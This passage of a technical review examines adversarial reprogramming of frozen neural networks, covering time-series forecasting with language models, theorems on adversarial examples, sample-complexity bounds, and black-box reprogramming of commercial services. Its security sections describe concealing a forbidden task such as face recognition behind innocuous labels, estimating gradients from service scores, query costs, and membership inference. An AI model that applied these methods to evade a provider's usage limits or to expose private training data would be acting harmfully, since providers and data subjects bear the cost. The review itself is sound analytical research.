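Here K is the number of source classes, and W₁ is the smallest average distance that the network's raw scores for reprogrammed series must move to match the distribution of its raw scores for real speech. The bound supports the intuition that a program should make unfamiliar data produce familiar responses. With 35 classes, though, 2√K is about 11.8, while the error, a distance between two lists of probabilities, can never exceed √2, or about 1.41. The bound is therefore informative only if W₁ is below about 0.12. It may still help to rank source networks, which is how Yang and colleagues use it.

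### Time series in a language model

In *Time-LLM*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to use a frozen language model to forecast time series, which means continuing a series rather than classifying it. The source network was usually Llama-7B, which has nearly seven billion weights.

Their input map first splits a record with several variables into separate series. It rescales each series to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then cuts it into short pieces that may overlap. For a series of 96 measurements cut into pieces of 16 with a step of 8, their formula gives 12 pieces. A linear layer turns each piece into a vector.

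A second step expresses these vectors through the model's own vocabulary. The program learns a small set of prototypes, which are weighted combinations of word embeddings. An attention layer compares every piece with every prototype and returns

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where Q comes from the pieces of the series, K and V come from the prototypes, and d is the length of each vector being compared. A piece that rises briefly and then falls might thus become a mixture of prototypes for "short up" and "steady down". Jin and colleagues intended this to keep the series within the space of representations that the language model knows. But learned linear layers transform the prototypes before the mixing and the result after it, so nothing confines the final vectors to mixtures of word embeddings.

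The model also receives an ordinary written prompt before the series. The prompt describes the dataset, states the forecasting task, and lists statistics such as the minimum, the maximum, the direction of the trend and the five most important time lags. Ordinary code calculates those statistics, so the input map does even more of the computation. A learned linear layer then converts the frozen model's outputs for the series into the forecast.

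Jin and colleagues report that *Time-LLM* beat specialised forecasting models, especially with little or no training data from the target series. They attribute this to the language model's pattern recognition and reasoning skills carrying over to the measurements.

### Forecasting without the language model

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested this explanation by removing the language model. In one version, they passed the encoded series straight to the final layer. In two others, they replaced the model with a single attention layer or a single transformer block, trained from scratch. They trained the remaining parts as before.

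The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and measurement, so lower is better. The four ETT datasets contain readings from electrical transformers. The published column comes from Jin and colleagues, and the others come from tests by Tan and colleagues.

| Dataset | Time-LLM, published | Time-LLM, repeated | Model removed | Attention layer | Transformer block |
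|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.423 | 0.432 | 0.419 | 0.437 | 0.439 |
| ETTh2 | 0.383 | 0.396 | 0.383 | 0.389 | 0.394 |
| ETTm1 | 0.371 | 0.377 | 0.371 | 0.376 | 0.377 |
| ETTm2 | 0.329 | 0.315 | 0.307 | 0.314 | 0.310 |
| Influenza | 0.801 | 0.894 | 0.924 | 0.849 | 0.837 |
| Weather | 0.257 | 0.270 | 0.272 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Traffic | 0.263 | 0.281 | 0.295 | 0.276 | 0.275 |
| Electricity use | 0.252 | 0.259 | 0.269 | 0.260 | 0.254 |

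Tan and colleagues compared their repeated run of *Time-LLM* with three simplified versions on 13 datasets, using two measures of error. At least one simplified version did better in all 26 comparisons, though taking the best of three slightly favors the simplified versions. Removing the language model gave a lower absolute error on eight of the 13 datasets and a higher one on five, while the version with a single attention layer did better on ten. The full system has 6,652 million parameters, about 12,000 times as many as the 0.55 million in the version with the attention layer. Training the full system on the weather data took 3,003 minutes.

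The results are less one-sided when the simplified versions are compared with the published figures. On absolute error, the best simplified version beats the published figures on three of the eight datasets, ties on two and loses on three. On squared error, the published figures are better on six of the eight. Jin and colleagues may have found better settings than those used in the repeated runs, but similar tuning might have improved the simplified versions too. The repeated runs are the fairer comparison because only the language model changed.

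Other results by Tan and colleagues support the same conclusion. Giving the language models random weights did not affect the forecasts. Shuffling the series gave no evidence that the models had transferred what they learned about order from text, and the language models didn't help when only a tenth of the training data was available. In *Time-LLM*, the trained layers at both ends seem to be enough for forecasting. A transformer adds each layer's result to its input instead of replacing it, so information from the first trained layers can get past the frozen model to the last trained layer with little change.

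Tan and colleagues found much the same with two other systems. Simplified versions beat OneFitsAll in 19 of 26 comparisons and CALF in 22 of 26. Both systems adjust some of the language model's weights, so they are not strictly reprogramming, but even with those adjustments the language model was not clearly useful.

These tests concern forecasting from past measurements. In the notes to their published code, Tan and colleagues say that language models have great potential for forecasts that use context. A report that a factory will close next week, for example, contains information that past electricity readings lack and that a small attention layer cannot use. Tan and colleagues also present a small forecaster, PAttn, which cuts a series into pieces and applies attention, and report that it beats most of the systems based on language models.

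### Crossing by changing the weights

Recent work on transfer between kinds of data often doesn't keep the network frozen. In *Rethinking Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning*, Tran, Dao and colleagues (2026) first train an input map for the new data and then fit a predictor for the target task. They report better results than three earlier fine-tuning methods on most tasks in two collections, one covering ten kinds of data and the other covering simulations of physical systems.

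Yang and colleagues' bound for speech models assumes that a label map can turn the target loss into the source loss, and measures only how far apart the network's responses are. Tran and colleagues' theory suggests that this bound leaves out a term they call feature-label distortion, which measures how uncertain the target label remains when the source label is known.

Suppose the new data include machine readings that the network represents just like pictures of cats, and half of those machines are faulty. The perfect match between representations is useless because "cat" could mean either answer, so the distortion is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the network's labels for such inputs are half "cat" and half "dog", each label can stand for one answer and the distortion can be zero. A program that makes new data resemble old data can therefore make the target task harder. The methods in these comparisons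 all start from pretrained networks, so their ranking doesn't show how much pretraining helps.

### Why the two directions differ

A program can easily map a finite list of symbols into continuous space without losing information, by giving each symbol its own point. It can place the points wherever they work best for the source network. Training moves them gradually, using a gradient at every step.

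A signal sent to a model that accepts only tokens has to be expressed in the model's existing tokens. One way is to write the measurements as digits. Jin and colleagues object that this can't describe a series without loss, and that different models split the same number differently, so 0.61 may become "0", ".", "6", "1" or "0", ".", "61". The first objection is too strong for stored data, since a computer keeps only finitely many digits and can write them all out. The length of the input is a more practical obstacle. At four tokens per measurement, the 16,000 samples in one second of speech would take 64,000 tokens, not counting separators.

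The other way is to round the signal's values. If an input map divides the signal's range into 1,000 levels and assigns one token to each, rounding moves a value by at most 0.05 percent of the range, which is harmless for many tasks. But level 500 might become "river" and level 501 "tax", so the network's response to one level no longer helps predict its response to the next. Better choices of tokens may exist, but finding them requires a search among all possible assignments.

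Losing information therefore matters less than losing control over the encoding. *Time-LLM* avoids the problem by supplying vectors, which requires access to the model's embeddings. In that respect, it sends continuous data into continuous input. Proca and colleagues had earlier tried the harder task of reprogramming a text classifier to handle images, but their published abstract reports no accuracy. An experimenter could directly measure how much using tokens hurts performance by giving one frozen language model the same signals twice, once as learned vectors and once as rounded values with learned token assignments, and then repeating both runs without the model.

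## What the theorems assume about the input space

Experiments on discrete input usually change the network, the data and the search along with the kind of input, so they can't isolate the effect of discreteness. A theorem's assumptions are explicit, so we can check whether it needs continuous input. Some theorems show that nearly every input has an adversarial example nearby. Others show how many examples of the target task are enough to find a good program.

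### Concentration of measure

The existence theorems for adversarial examples rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, describe a space as concentrated if any set with, say, 1 percent of the probability is a short distance from almost all points, such as 99 percent. If a classifier gets 1 percent of inputs wrong in such a space, almost every input is close to an error, however the classifier works.

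Coin tosses show how this happens. A string of 10,000 fair random bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose a classifier is wrong only on strings with fewer than about 4,884 ones, which make up 1 percent of all strings. A typical string has about 5,000 ones, so changing about 116 of them to zeros, little more than 1 percent of the bits, produces an error. For strings of n bits, the standard deviation is proportional to √n, so the share of bits an attacker must change shrinks as strings get longer.

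This classifier is the worst case for the attacker. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) use a theorem from the 1960s to show that no other error region of the same size is harder to reach. They use Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. For long uniform strings, they find that at most 1.17√n flips raise the share of vulnerable inputs from 1 to 50 percent, and at most 2.34√n raise it to 99 percent. For strings of any length, they prove slightly weaker bounds of 1.52√n and 3.04√n.

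### A bound for independent symbols

A simpler argument also covers bits that are independent but not fair. It uses McDiarmid's inequality, which *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) states for any product distribution, meaning one where the symbols are independent of each other. Let f be a function of n independent symbols that changes by at most 1 when one symbol changes, and let a be its average. Then

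Pr[f ≤ a − b] ≤ exp(−2b²/n).

Let D(x) be the Hamming distance from x to the nearest error, and let μ be the probability of an error. Changing one symbol changes D by at most 1, so the inequality applies. Since D is zero exactly on the errors, setting b = a gives

μ = Pr[D ≤ 0] ≤ exp(−2a²/n), and therefore a ≤ √(n ln(1/μ)/2).

This limits the average distance to an error. Applying the inequality to −D shows that D exceeds its average by b or more with probability at most exp(−2b²/n), which equals one half when b = √(n ln 2/2). At least half of all inputs are therefore within

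√(n ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n ln 2/2)

changes of an error. The table gives the result for a classifier that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs.

| Number of symbols | Changes | Share of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 67 | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 211 | 2.1% |
| 268,203 | 1,091 | 0.4% |

The bound is very strong for inputs as long as Inception V3's but nearly useless for a 20-word sentence. Even for strings of 20 fair bits, the exact theorem of Diochnos and colleagues requires six flips to guarantee that half of all strings can reach an error.

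The derivation does not use the size of the alphabet. It holds for bits, tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and real-valued pixels, as long as they are independent and distance is the number of positions changed.

### The continuous cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved comparable results for continuous input. They treat an image as a point in the cube [0,1]ⁿ, with each of the n values between 0 for black and 1 for white. A classifier divides the cube into one region per class. Each class c has a probability density that never exceeds a number U_c, which is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the cube and larger otherwise.

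Suppose the classifier assigns at most half the cube to class c. A random input from that class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U_c (1 − Φ(√(2π) ε)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The shorter formula printed in the theorem contains exp(−2πε²), but the inequality behind it supports only exp(−πε²).

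For a class spread evenly over the cube, a distance of 1 is enough in 99.4 percent of cases. A change of that length can turn one value from black to white, or move all 784 values of an MNIST digit by 1/28 of the range, about 9 levels out of 255. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, n, but the cube's diagonal has length √n, so the change becomes smaller relative to the diagonal as images grow.

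A second theorem limits how many values the attacker changes, and the probability is then at least

1 − 2U_c exp(−ε²/n),

where ε is now a number of values. For a class spread evenly, 65 of MNIST's 784 values suffice in 99 percent of cases. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* contains the same inequality for independent symbols of any kind, so this result at least owes nothing to continuity.

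The Euclidean theorem doesn't require continuous pixel values either. A classifier for stored images with 256 levels can be extended to the whole cube by first rounding every value to the nearest level, and the theorem covers the extended classifier. Rounding can increase the distance between two points by at most one level per value, or √n/255 in total. For an MNIST digit, that raises the distance of 1 to at most 1.11. With only two levels, rounding could add √n, the entire diagonal of the cube, and the guarantee would be trivial. Very coarse input therefore needs the Hamming version, which gives a separate guarantee.

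### Why the theorems say little about real data

These proofs depend on high dimension and independence, and real data have less of both than their format suggests. For example, a string of 10,000 bits might consist of 20 independent bits, each repeated 500 times. The bound for 20 symbols then applies to the blocks, and it comes to nine blocks, or 4,500 bit flips. Treating all 10,000 bits as independent would wrongly give a bound of 211 flips.

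Shafahi and colleagues make the same point with enlarged digits. They replace each MNIST pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, which multiplies the number of dimensions by b². They prove that the Euclidean distance needed to fool the best possible classifier grows by a factor of b, and so does the image's Euclidean length, so enlarging the digits does not change how hard they are to attack. In experiments, ordinary networks were less robust on enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones behaved as the theorem predicts. CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than digits enlarged to almost the same number of dimensions, presumably because neighbouring pixels in photographs are less strongly correlated.

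Correlation between pixels affects the formulas through U_c, which can be enormous. If each of the 784 values in a class covers only half the brightness range, U_c is 2⁷⁸⁴ even when the values are independent. The Euclidean theorem then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 13, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by almost half the range. The theorem for sparse changes guarantees nothing for changes to fewer than 654 of the 784 values.

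Text fits these assumptions worse. Many inputs are only a few dozen tokens long, and replacing 9 words of a 20-word sentence makes it a different sentence. Longer documents have enough words, but the words aren't independent, since each depends heavily on those around it. Drawing words independently would produce almost nothing but gibberish, so the theorem would describe the classifier's behaviour on gibberish. The theorem also assumes the attacker can replace any word with any other, whereas realistic attacks must choose from a list of synonyms or meet some other test of meaning.

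The theorems also depend on how an adversarial example is defined. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) classifies the theorem for the cube as one about changes in the prediction. Under that definition, an attack succeeds whenever the prediction changes, even if the attack reverses a text's meaning and the new prediction is correct. Diochnos and colleagues count only changed inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. They illustrate the difference with rules that answer yes only when certain bits are all 1. A classifier that learns such a rule exactly makes no errors, but flipping one bit can still change its answer.

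Diochnos and colleagues write that the proven bounds don't cover the distributions that generate images or voices, and for that reason Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a way to estimate concentration from actual datasets. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how distance is measured. Researchers are still studying the existence of adversarial examples in particular kinds of network, for instance in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025).

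Adversarial examples can exist without an attacker being able to find them, and Shafahi and colleagues mention computational difficulty as a possible protection. This protection fails for independent symbols under Hamming distance, where *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives algorithms that find nearby errors in polynomial time, so the work grows only as a fixed power of the input's length. The difficulty of searching over real text must therefore come from something these theorems leave out, such as dependence between words or restrictions on which words may change.

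### Counting what a program can do

An existence theorem allows a different change for every input, while one program has to work for all inputs of the target task. In their 2026 learnability theory, Ye and colleagues therefore count the ways a program and a label map can classify a set of inputs.

Take m inputs of the target task. Under a given input map, the source network returns a list of m source labels, which Ye and colleagues call a reachable pattern. The label map then turns this list into target answers. Let R(m) be the largest number of reachable patterns that the allowed input maps can produce on any m inputs, and let L(m) be the largest number of answer lists that the allowed label maps can make from one reachable pattern. The number of answer lists that the whole system can produce is then at most

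R(m) × L(m).

For example, suppose one program makes a network label three pictures "cat, cat, dog" and another makes it "cat, dog, dog". Each label can stand for yes or no, so there are four label maps. The bound on the number of yes/no labelings is 2 × 4 = 8, but the actual number is six, because both programs can produce "yes, yes, yes" and "no, no, no".

Only labels that the target inputs reach add to L(m). With 1,000 source labels and two target classes there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ label maps, but if the inputs reach at most three labels, at most eight of these maps classify the inputs differently.

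Their first theorem turns the count into a guarantee. Someone trains on n independent examples and gets within η of the lowest training error that any allowed program and label map can achieve. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting system's error on new inputs exceeds that of the best allowed system by at most

η + 4√6 √((ln R(2n) + ln L(2n) + ln(1/δ))/n).

A system that can produce only a few different lists of answers is less likely to fit the training examples by luck, so its training error is a better guide to its error on new inputs.

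The theorem doesn't assume any distance on the input space, so inputs may be pictures, token strings or DNA. It does require the source network to return only its top label. Discrete inputs can still affect the result through η, because the theorem takes the quality of the search as given. If a search over tokens gets stuck far from the best program, η is large and more examples won't reduce it.

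### The check on handwritten digits

In the experiments with digits lying on their side, Ye and colleagues avoided the search problem by testing every allowed combination of rotation and label map. They used three trained copies each of a fully connected network and a convolutional network, with 20 random draws of training examples for each copy. The table gives the error in percent on new digits and the number of answer lists they counted on 3,200 examples.

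| Rotations | Label maps | Answer lists | Fully connected, 50 examples | Fully connected, 3,200 examples | Convolutional, 50 examples | Convolutional, 3,200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Single threshold | 20 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| None | All | 1,024 | 44.2 | 39.8 | 40.1 | 35.4 |
| Four | Single threshold | 74 | 39.7 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 33.5 |
| Four | All | 4,090 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

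The product bound is 4 × 20 = 80 in the third row and 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 in the fourth. Both counts fall short of it by six because every rotation can produce the same two constant answers, "all odd" and "all even".

The search over all four rotations and all label maps found the rotation that turns the digits upright in every run, even with 50 examples. The formula's guarantee is much weaker. At 95 percent confidence and with 3,200 examples, it allows an excess error of 58 percentage points, which is more than the gap between a perfect classifier and guessing. Reducing that to 10 points would take about 109,000 examples. The experiment supports the idea that both parts of the wrapper matter, but it doesn't show that the formula predicts how many examples a real task needs.

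### Programs added to the input

Ye and colleagues get explicit rates for programs of the form x + Mθ, where θ contains p learned values and the fixed matrix M determines where they go in the input x. This form covers a frame added around an image but not words added to a text.

Suppose there is a single learned value, θ, and the source network has ten labels whose scores are linear in the input. Each picture involves 45 comparisons between pairs of labels, and the result of each comparison changes at no more than one value of θ. For m pictures, these points cut the line of possible values into at most 45m + 1 intervals, and the labels stay the same within each interval. With p learned values, flat boundaries divide a p-dimensional space, and the number of regions grows roughly as the p-th power of m. The logarithm of that number therefore grows in proportion to p.

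If d measures the complexity of the label maps, the number of examples sufficient for an excess error of ε is, apart from logarithmic factors, proportional to

(p + d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

For a fully connected ReLU network with L hidden layers, p(L + 1) replaces p. Ye and colleagues expect a similar count for many convolutional networks, but say that transformers need different methods because attention and some other operations don't produce flat boundaries. The explicit rate is therefore unproven for transformers, which most language models use, even when their inputs are vectors instead of tokens.

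The lower bound on the number of training examples uses an artificial task with two classes. Some of the task's answers depend on yes-or-no choices in the program, and the others depend on yes-or-no choices in the label map. Each training label is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Learning the program's choices reveals nothing about the label map's, so any learning method needs a number of examples proportional to the total number of choices divided by ε².

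The upper and lower bounds have the same form but very different constants. Ignoring the confidence term, the upper bound on excess error is about 170 times the lower bound, so the numbers of examples they imply differ by a factor of 28,000. The lower bound applies only to this one family of tasks, so an ordinary task may need far fewer examples.

A second artificial experiment shows that freedom in the program and freedom in the label map can increase error equally. It has 16 inputs in eight pairs, and each label is wrong with probability 0.1. Ye and colleagues either let the program swap the two inputs in some of the pairs or let the label map swap their answers. With eight training examples, the excess error was 4.8 percentage points when two pairs could be swapped and 17.7 points when all eight could, and it fell to zero by 512 examples. The program and the label map necessarily gave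 identical results because both versions contain the same set of classifiers.

### The error that more examples can't remove

The earlier split of the remaining error into lost information and a restricted label map also holds for any kind of input. For an input map g, let E_all(g) be the lowest error that any label map could achieve, E_H(g) the lowest error with the allowed label maps, and E* the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. The remaining error is the smallest value over all allowed g of

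[E_all(g) − E*] + [E_H(g) − E_all(g)].

The first bracket is the information lost through the input map g, and the second is the effect of restricting the label maps. Both depend on g, so the input map that preserves the most information may not be the one that best suits the allowed label maps.

For this sum to be small, the source labels only have to separate inputs with different correct answers. The reprogrammed inputs don't have to resemble the source network's training data. Resemblance does matter in a separate upper bound by Ye and colleagues, which adds up the mismatch between the two tasks, the source network's error, and the difference in that error between reprogrammed and ordinary inputs. A small total means the remaining error is small, but the error can also be small when the total is large.

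Both bracketed terms can be zero even when the source network contributes almost nothing, as with the stored pictures. Training affects the result only through the source labels, so a random network whose labels happened to separate the classes would do just as well.

### How many examples a finite set of programs needs

The set of possible programs is finite on any real computer, for both images and text, so a textbook argument gives a sharper bound than the theorem above. The following calculation is mine, not Ye and colleagues'.

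Let N be the number of combinations of program and label map. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one fixed combination's error on n examples differs from its true error by more than t is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). The probability that this happens to any of the N combinations is at most N times as large. If it happens to none of them, the combination with the lowest training error is within 2t of the best one. For an excess error of 0.1, t must be 0.05, and at 95 percent confidence the required number of examples is

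n = 200 ln(40N).

A prompt of ten free tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, with ten source labels and two target labels, allows 50,000¹⁰ prompts and 2¹⁰ label maps, so ln(40N) is about 119 and n is about 24,000 examples. The theorem of Ye and colleagues would require about 1.1 million for the same guarantee.

A program that fills a 299-by-299 colour image has 268,203 values with 256 possible levels each. With the same label maps, n rises to about 300 million. The table adds two other kinds of program from earlier experiments. Each of the ten vectors is the size of a RoBERTa-large embedding. The last row is for the lookup table that rewrites Arabic tweets in film-review vocabulary, assuming it always chooses the token with the highest score.

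| Program | Bits to store it | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens from 50,000 | 156 | 24,000 |
| 10 vectors of 1,024 values, 16 bits each | 164,000 | 23 million |
| 268,203 image values, 8 bits each | 2.1 million | 300 million |
| 47.75 million table entries, 32 bits each | 1.5 billion | 210 billion |

The tokens and the image are both discrete, but their bounds differ by a factor of more than 12,000. The program with the highest bound also produces discrete input. The bounds depend on the number of programs, which is not determined by whether the source network accepts tokens or pixels.

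These figures are worst-case guarantees, and training can succeed with far fewer examples. The 2018 image frames had far more learned values than training examples, yet they worked almost as well on new digits as on the training digits. Many settings of a large program probably produce the same answers, and gradient training searches only a small part of them.

A low bound doesn't mean that a program is accurate. A ten-token program needs few training examples because it can select relatively few behaviours, and even the best of those may be inaccurate. The comparison of soft and hard prompts on RoBERTa fits this trade-off, since learned vectors did better than tokens only with enough training examples.

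### The assumptions side by side

The table lists what each theorem requires. "Distance" means a distance that the theorem itself uses to limit changes to the input.

| Theorem | Input space | Distance | Distribution | Permitted changes or programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, small changes | Continuous cube | Euclidean and related distances | Bounded density for each class | Any move up to ε within the cube |
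| Shafahi and colleagues, sparse changes | Continuous cube | Number of values changed | Bounded density for each class | Any new values at up to ε positions |
| Diochnos and colleagues | Bit strings | Hamming | Uniform | Any flips up to a limit |
| *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* | Lists of symbols or numbers | Hamming | Independent positions | Any replacements up to a limit |
| Ye and colleagues, general bound | Any | None | Any, with independent examples | Any fixed set of input maps and label maps |
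| Ye and colleagues, added programs | Real vectors | None | Any, with independent examples | One learned vector added to every input |
| Englert and Lazić, random networks | Real vectors, with data at the corners of a cube | None | Opposite corners with independent sign flips | One real-valued vector added to every input |

The last row mixes the two kinds of input. Englert and Lazić's data are discrete, because every coordinate takes one of two values, but their program is a real-valued vector, and adding it moves the data off the corners. A network that accepted only corners could not take the result as input. Zero is the only vector that can be added to every corner and always give a corner. For example, if a coordinate can be 1 or −1, subtracting 2 turns 1 into −1 but also turns −1 into −3. A program for purely discrete input has to replace symbols or occupy positions of its own, and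 the theorem about random networks doesn't cover either method.

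## Whether reprogramming is a threat or a way to reuse models

The term "adversarial reprogramming" comes from security research, but many later papers treat the technique as a way to adapt a network using few resources. It is an attack if the network's owner would object to the new task. How much harm or good it does depends on the resources it requires and the alternatives available to the person using it.

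### Stolen computation and forbidden tasks

The argument that reprogramming is a security threat goes back to Elsayed and colleagues, who worried about two kinds of abuse. Someone could use a free public service, such as one that labels photographs, for work the provider never meant to pay for, or make a service perform a task that its provider forbids.

The second worry is more serious, because reprogramming can conceal the task. Suppose a company sells a general image classifier but refuses to sell face recognition. A customer who reprograms the classifier to recognise faces sends in framed pictures and gets back labels such as "white shark". The customer's own label map then turns those labels into names, so the labels the company returns show no sign of face recognition.

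Theft of computation is less plausible for image classifiers. A paying customer isn't stealing it, and anyone can download a good ImageNet network and run it at home. Someone who wants to perform a forbidden task can also use a free network, unless the task requires something only the service can do.

### Reusing a frozen network

Pin-Yu Chen, the IBM researcher who wrote *Model Reprogramming*, is a leading advocate of reprogramming as a way to reuse models. In medical imaging, for example, labelled images are scarce and expensive, and a large network trained on a few hundred of them may memorise them. Adjusting a pretrained network's weights helps but requires access to those weights, while reprogramming needs only a program and a label map.

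Freezing the network also lets one copy serve many tasks. A hundred frames like those used in 2018 together contain only about as many numbers as one Inception V3. Li and colleagues, who reprogrammed CLIP in 2026, add that a frozen network keeps its pretrained knowledge, while retraining can erase some of it. They cite applications of reprogramming to images, graphs, sound and language.

### Estimating gradients from scores

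Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, extended reprogramming to image services that return scores but reveal neither weights nor gradients. They kept the 2018 frame and estimated its gradient by trial. Let W be the program's d learned numbers and f(W) the loss. They draw a random direction U of length 1, move the program a small distance β along it, and calculate

d · [(f(W + βU) − f(W)) / β] · U.

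They average this over q random directions, so each image takes q + 1 queries, one with the current program and one for each direction.

Suppose a program has two values and the true gradient is (3, 4). A small move along (1, 0) has a slope of 3, which gives the estimate 2 × 3 × (1, 0) = (6, 0). A move along (0, 1) gives the estimate (0, 8). The two estimates average to the true gradient, (3, 4), but neither one alone points in its direction.

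Real programs have far more values than the number of directions it is practical to use. In one task, Tsai and colleagues used 25 directions for a frame for Inception V3 that had 148,203 values. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then typically about √(25/148,203), or 0.013, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Almost all of each step is noise, so training relies on the noise cancelling out over many steps.

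The label map assigned each target class a group of ImageNet labels and averaged the scores of the labels in that group. Choosing the groups based on the labels the network already gave the target images raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points over random groups.

The table gives accuracies in percent for a ResNet-50. The autism data are correlations between activity in different brain regions, drawn as pictures.

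| Target task | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Reprogrammed with gradients | Reprogrammed with scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism (2 classes) | 51.55 | 52.88 | 72.99 | 70.33 |
| Diabetic eye disease (5 classes) | 73.44 | 76.63 | 80.48 | 79.33 |
| Skin lesions (7 classes) | 72.10 | 76.90 | 82.05 | 81.71 |

Working without gradients lowered accuracy by less than three points. But these results are weak evidence that reprogramming beats fine-tuning. The baselines were trained without data augmentation, which normally helps when data are scarce. On skin lesions, a fine-tuned Inception V3 reached only 68.63 percent accuracy, although about 70 percent of the images in the full collection belong to one class. If the test images had similar proportions, always predicting that class would have been more accurate. Tsai and colleagues also didn't compare their method with a linear classifier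 or an untrained network, so it isn't clear how much the network's training on photographs contributed.

### Counting the queries

Tsai and colleagues also reprogrammed commercial services. Clarifai's moderation service sorts images into five classes, such as "gore", "drugs" and "safe". Reprogrammed to recognise autism, it reached 67.32 percent accuracy after about 23,800 queries, which cost $23.04. For diabetic eye disease, it reached 72.75 percent for $31.68. A traffic-sign classifier built with Microsoft's Custom Vision cost $20.46 to reprogram for autism and reached 67.80 percent according to the results table, or 69.15 percent according to the text. The autism test set had only about 104 people, so the autism accuracies are uncertain by four or five points in either direction.

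The bills are low because the runs used few queries. The Microsoft run used 930 training images and ten directions. At 11 queries per image, that gives the reported total of 10,230. This is a single pass through the images, or about 47 steps of 20 images each. It is surprising that the program learned much from so few steps with such noisy gradients. A longer run would cost proportionally more.

Training on 1,000 images for 20 passes, with 11 queries per image in each pass, takes 220,000 queries. At the list price of *Amazon Rekognition*, an AWS image-analysis service, the first million images in a month are $0.0010 each, so training would cost $220. Classifying a million new images with the finished program would cost another $1,000. These figures only illustrate the scale of the costs, since a price list doesn't show whether a program would work on that service.

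Reprogramming may take far more than 220,000 queries. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* reports 612.84 million calls for Tsai and colleagues' method across ten datasets, with CLIP as the source network. That averages about 61 million calls per dataset, which would cost about $61,000 at the same price before volume discounts.

### Using the service only once per image

The method in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, called AReS, avoids most of these queries by reprogramming a different network. The user first sends each training image to the service once, unaltered, and records the scores. The user then trains a linear layer on top of a frozen local network to reproduce those scores. Finally, the user trains a program for the local network with exact gradients, and the finished system runs without contacting the service.

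The main commercial test used EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures in ten classes, with 16 training pictures per class and 8,100 test pictures. BlackVIP is an older method that uses a local network to generate a different pattern for each picture and also estimates gradients from queries. The costs include both training and testing.

| Method | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o cost | Clarifai accuracy | Clarifai cost |
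|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service asked directly | 59.4% | $14.60 | – | – |
| Tsai and colleagues | 59.1% | $72.20 | 68.1% | $48.10 |
| BlackVIP | 60.1% | $101.00 | 72.1% | $67.30 |
| AReS | 87.2% | $0.30 | 83.2% | $0.20 |

The two older methods hardly changed GPT-4o's accuracy. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* attributes this to the model's ability to ignore added patterns and gives an example in which GPT-4o mentions the alteration but still identifies the flower.

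The experimenters obtained the scores by asking GPT-4o to write a confidence between 0 and 1 for each class, which could also explain it. If the model writes 0.8 both before and after a small change to the program, the estimated slope is zero. A continuous input then gives no usable gradient because the output changes in steps.

The search was also short. Judging by the bills, Tsai and colleagues' method used about 32,000 training queries and BlackVIP about 48,000, a tiny fraction of what they used on CLIP. But more queries may not have helped, because both methods also failed on LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, after roughly one million and ten million queries respectively.

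AReS is clearly the cheapest, but most of its accuracy comes from the local network. A program and a linear classifier trained on a local network reached 80.1 percent accuracy on EuroSAT without any service. If the local network was the same, GPT-4o added about seven points and Clarifai about three.

The service adds even less when it has specialised knowledge that the local network lacks. In a test on skin lesions, a service model trained on dermatology images scored 62.5 percent when queried directly, and AReS scored 63.6 percent. AReS did much worse than CLIP queried directly on photographs of food (68.8 against 85.9 percent) and cars (43.2 against 65.2 percent).

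These results weaken the argument that reprogramming is a security threat to image classifiers. People without a suitable network of their own gain the most from reprogramming a service, but good local networks are free. However, with only four training pictures per class, BlackVIP reached 69.3 percent on EuroSAT, compared with 66.1 for AReS and 59.7 for the local system. Querying the service throughout training can therefore still help when data are extremely scarce, the situation that advocates of reuse emphasise.

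### Finding out what a model was trained on

Reprogramming can also reveal information about a network's training data. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to determine whether a particular record was in that data. An outsider could use this to violate someone's privacy, or an auditor could check whether a company trained on data it had promised to leave out.

Huang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Repromia*, trained a program to make this difference easier to see. For language models, the program is a soft prompt placed before the text. Each token then gets the score

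z = (log p − μ)/σ,

where p is the probability the model gives to the token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary. A token with log p = −6, μ = −12 and σ = 2 scores 3. The text's score is the average over its lowest-scoring tokens, because a model that has memorised a text should find even its unusual words fairly predictable. Training adjusts the soft prompt so that texts known to be in the training data score higher than texts known to be absent.

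Huang and colleagues tested their method on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages. They measured its AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent. With passages of 128 tokens, the method averaged 94.1 percent over six models, compared with 86.1 percent for the best earlier method.

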